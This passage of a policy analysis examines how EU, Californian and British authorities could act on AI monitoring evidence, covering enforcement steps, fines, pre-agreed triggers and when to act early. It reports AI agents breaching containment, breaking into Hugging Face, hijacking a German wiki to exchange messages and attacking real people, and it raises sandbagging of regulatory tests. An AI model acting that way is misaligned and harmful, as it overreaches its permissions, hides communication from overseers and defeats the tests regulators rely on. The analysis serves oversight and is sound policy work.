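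| Step | Evidence needed | Who decides, and how fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified alert | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class | A majority of the panel; the AI Office responds within two weeks |
| Information request | A question that the office needs answered to assess compliance | The Commission, which sets the deadline |
| Evaluation | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board |
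| Request to reduce a risk | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" | The Commission; no fixed time |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission; no fixed time |
| Urgent interim measures | A risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act | The Commission, before it opens formal proceedings |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent breach | The Commission; the company has at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings |

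The European Commission's *Article 93* requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but sets no such condition for withdrawing the model. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal, the harsher step, so the AI Office would be unwise to skip the evaluation. If a developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

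Interim measures are faster. Under its procedural rules of July 2026, the European Commission can urgently keep a model off the market if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act (a prima facie finding of an infringement). If a developer followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model, the Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a large company at 3% of worldwide turnover, which is €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to show the company every document mentioned in its preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. The company's outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full versions. An analyst should therefore keep measurements separate from opinions and note which evidence the regulator could disclose. A whistleblower's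 message or a secret test may be a good reason to start an inquiry, but using it to justify a fine could expose the source or spoil the test.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A new scaffold that let an old model complete a network intrusion might count as such a change, which is another reason to keep retesting old models.

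### The EU and the summer incidents

Until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' cooperation. In May it welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide Mythos (Agence Europe, *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5*, 2026). Euronext later reported officials as saying that both companies had told the Commission about the summer's agent incidents before they became public.

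The Commission seems to have sent at least two rounds of information requests, though news reports differ on whether it sent them in late August or October. In an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

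The questions about the incidents came later. According to the European Commission, the panel contributed to them after a special meeting on 9 October. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed. Virkkunen did not name the two companies as recipients until October, as inside-it.ch's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports, and this delay may have caused some confusion about dates. She had said in August that the safety questions had not gone to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some, so it is unclear whether both companies were in the first round.

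OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

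The investigations could rest on a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then not have to prove that the break-ins themselves were illegal under the Act. It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks covers internal testing, which lawyers dispute because the Act exempts research.

It is hard to tell how much monitoring contributed to these steps. The August questions would probably have gone out without the incidents, because the powers had just taken effect and security was an obvious place to start. The questions about containment clearly came from the incidents, but the Commission learned of those from the companies. Publicity may have increased the pressure to act.

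At least one of the Commission's questions does look like a product of monitoring. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. No single incident made that question urgent, and the panel had discussed the technical evidence on 9 October. In November, the AI Office presented its advisory forum with a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. A monitoring service could supply this kind of material, although the Commission hasn't disclosed whether its contractors contributed.

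The EU's July 2026 plan for cybersecurity and AI is a better example of a decision based on capability. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the commissioner argued that AI can write an exploit in minutes or hours for a fraction of what a human expert costs. The case for the plan did not depend on an agent having escaped.

The dates also matter in another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the report arrived before the press coverage, the reporting duty worked at least partly as intended. If it arrived afterwards, journalists may have done more than the reporting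 duty to alert the Commission.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. The Commission stated that it was still assessing replies 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. This period of nearly 4.5 months is almost as long as AISI's estimated doubling time for hacking ability. Some of the delay was unavoidable because the Commission's enforcement powers did not exist until August, and a rushed case might fail in court. But by the time the Commission decides, developers may have replaced the models involved.

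In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. They also ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Building that capacity seems more urgent, because the Commission can't judge the replies it already has without a way to check them.

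### California's response

*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The company had admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it had an obvious interest in appearing responsible. A large developer can also bear the cost of new rules more easily than a small one. Neither motive makes the proposal wrong, but legislators should judge each amendment by what it would have required of OpenAI in July.

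On 18 September, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. LAist links the order to alarm over the incidents. Publicity was probably the main cause, since SB 53 is unlikely to have required the companies to report any of the summer's breaches to the state. The governor can direct state agencies by order, but changing developers' duties under SB 53 would require new legislation.

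In November, the Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote recommended that California ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. The report treats how to sort incident information as a design choice that the state has to make early. This is sensible because even a detailed incident report is of little use if nobody has decided who reads it and what they may do next.

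California can do little to a developer even if the evidence is good. SB 53 does not let the state restrict or withdraw a model, as the EU can, and its maximum penalty is $1 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be more than a thousand times larger. The main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later policy, so its success depends on whether legislators use that evidence before the next widely reported incident forces them to.

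### Britain and the financial supervisors

Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that on the day AISI found its agents had acted against real people, it disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security. Monitoring prompted this response, since the public didn't learn of the incident until about a week later.

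A test result can follow the same route. AISI measures what a model can do, the NCSC learns what kind of attack to expect, and organisations can then get guidance on how to prepare. This can be much quicker than an EU case, because nobody has to prove that a developer broke the law. But a hospital can ignore the guidance, and neither AISI nor the NCSC can order a developer to withdraw a model.

AISI still has some influence over developers, as OpenAI's prompt disclosure of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions showed. But it relies on them for early access, so it is less able to press a company that refuses to cooperate. The British system works best when a developer wants to fix a problem but needs help finding it.

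Financial supervisors can act without any power over the developer, because they supervise the banks and insurers that an attacker might target. In summer 2026, Pinsent Masons reported that EU financial regulators had called on firms to quickly improve how they prevent, detect and manage cyber risks from frontier AI. The call covered frontier AI in general, so it isn't clear how much of it was a response to Mythos Preview. It seems to have been about what models could do, and a supervisor can ask about a bank's defences before the bank is attacked.

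This approach is especially useful for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. For example, a bank supervisor can ask whether each bank would withstand an attack that uses Birch. A briefing should therefore go to the authorities that supervise likely victims as well as to the AI Office.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Much of the delay between a finding and a decision comes from arguing about whether the finding is serious enough to act on. A regulator can have that argument in advance by agreeing on a trigger, a written rule that a particular result will lead to a particular action by a deadline. The thresholds that the EU's contractors develop with the AI Office could be used as triggers.

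Suppose the office is worried about open-weight models that can attack company networks. It might agree the following trigger, in which all the numbers are illustrative:

| Part | First stage | Second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | Ten attempts at a 20-hour simulated attack, with up to 100 million tokens each | Twenty attempts on a private simulation of similar difficulty |
| Threshold | At least one success | At least three successes |
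| Action | Within two days, warn national cyber agencies and send the developer a prepared information request | Within a week, begin consulting the AI Board on an evaluation, and discuss delaying the weights with the developer |
| Expiry | Six months | Six months |

The two stages balance speed against false alarms. If attempts are independent, a weak model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.95^10), while a strong model that succeeds in 30% has a 97% chance. The first stage therefore rarely misses a strong model but often flags a weak one. The chance of passing both stages is about 3% for the weak model and 94% for the strong one. The office can therefore start actions that need few resources as soon as a model passes the first stage, and save the resource-intensive ones for models that also pass the second.

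Kimi K3's single success in July would have met the first-stage threshold, and the results came out only four days before its weights were due for release. With a trigger and the necessary powers in place, the AI Office could have sent its request before the release. By contrast, processing a qualified alert could alone have taken two weeks after the panel voted.

A trigger should commit the regulator to starting a step but leave the outcome open. For example, the Commission can promise that an official will send a prepared letter within two days. It can't promise to withdraw every model that scores above a certain number, because it has to consider each case and hear the company.

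Thresholds also go out of date. If the token cap is too low for newer agents, the trigger may never go off. If every new model passes the test, the trigger goes off constantly and no longer helps the office choose between them. An expiry date forces officials to reconsider the threshold, which they should also do whenever testers report a much better scaffold.

Developers might also game a threshold. A company that knew the test could train its model to do badly on it, or stop training just below a compute limit. The regulator can publish which kinds of ability worry it and what action it will take, but keep the simulation private and change it regularly. It should also stay free to act on models below the threshold, since companies could otherwise treat a narrow pass as proof of safety.

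Regulators may be tempted to move a threshold too, especially when a popular model is about to cross it. Recording every change, with the date and the reason, makes this harder to do quietly. With these precautions, triggers are worth having for risks that testers can measure well, such as hacking. They are less suited to manipulation or loss of control, because officials would have more trouble agreeing on a test whose result should lead to action.

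### Acting early or waiting

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes an evidence dilemma. If governments act too soon, they may become stuck with policies that don't work, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first.

Whether a regulator should act on a warning depends on how much harm the action would do if the warning is wrong. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the net benefit of acting now if it is, and C the harm from acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C / (B + C).

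Suppose a warning to power companies would waste €1 million of staff time if the danger were not real and save €20 million if it were. The warning is worth sending if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Withdrawing a model might cost its users €200 million if the danger were not real and save €300 million if it were, so the probability would have to exceed 40%. A danger that British intelligence analysts would call "unlikely" would therefore justify the warning but not the withdrawal. Officials will rarely know these amounts precisely, but they can use rough figures to see whether they disagree about the evidence or about the costs.

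Two events from summer 2026 show the risks of overreacting and underreacting. The US government's export controls on Fable 5 led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone, although weaker models could identify the same software flaws. OpenAI staff, by contrast, let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. Pausing the test would have caused little disruption and might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

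Waiting to act is riskier when a developer is about to release a model's weights, because the developer can fix a model it hosts but not copies that others have downloaded. The AI Office should therefore accept weaker evidence for asking a developer to delay a weight release by a week than for asking it to withdraw a hosted model. A short delay harms the developer relatively little, and the extra tests may show that the model can be released safely.

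If a regulator sends a warning whenever the probability exceeds 5%, most of its warnings may prove unnecessary, and the power companies may stop reading them. The cost of an unnecessary warning, C, should include this loss of attention, which is easy to overlook. If including it raised C from €1 million to €5 million, a warning would be worth sending only when the probability exceeded 20%.
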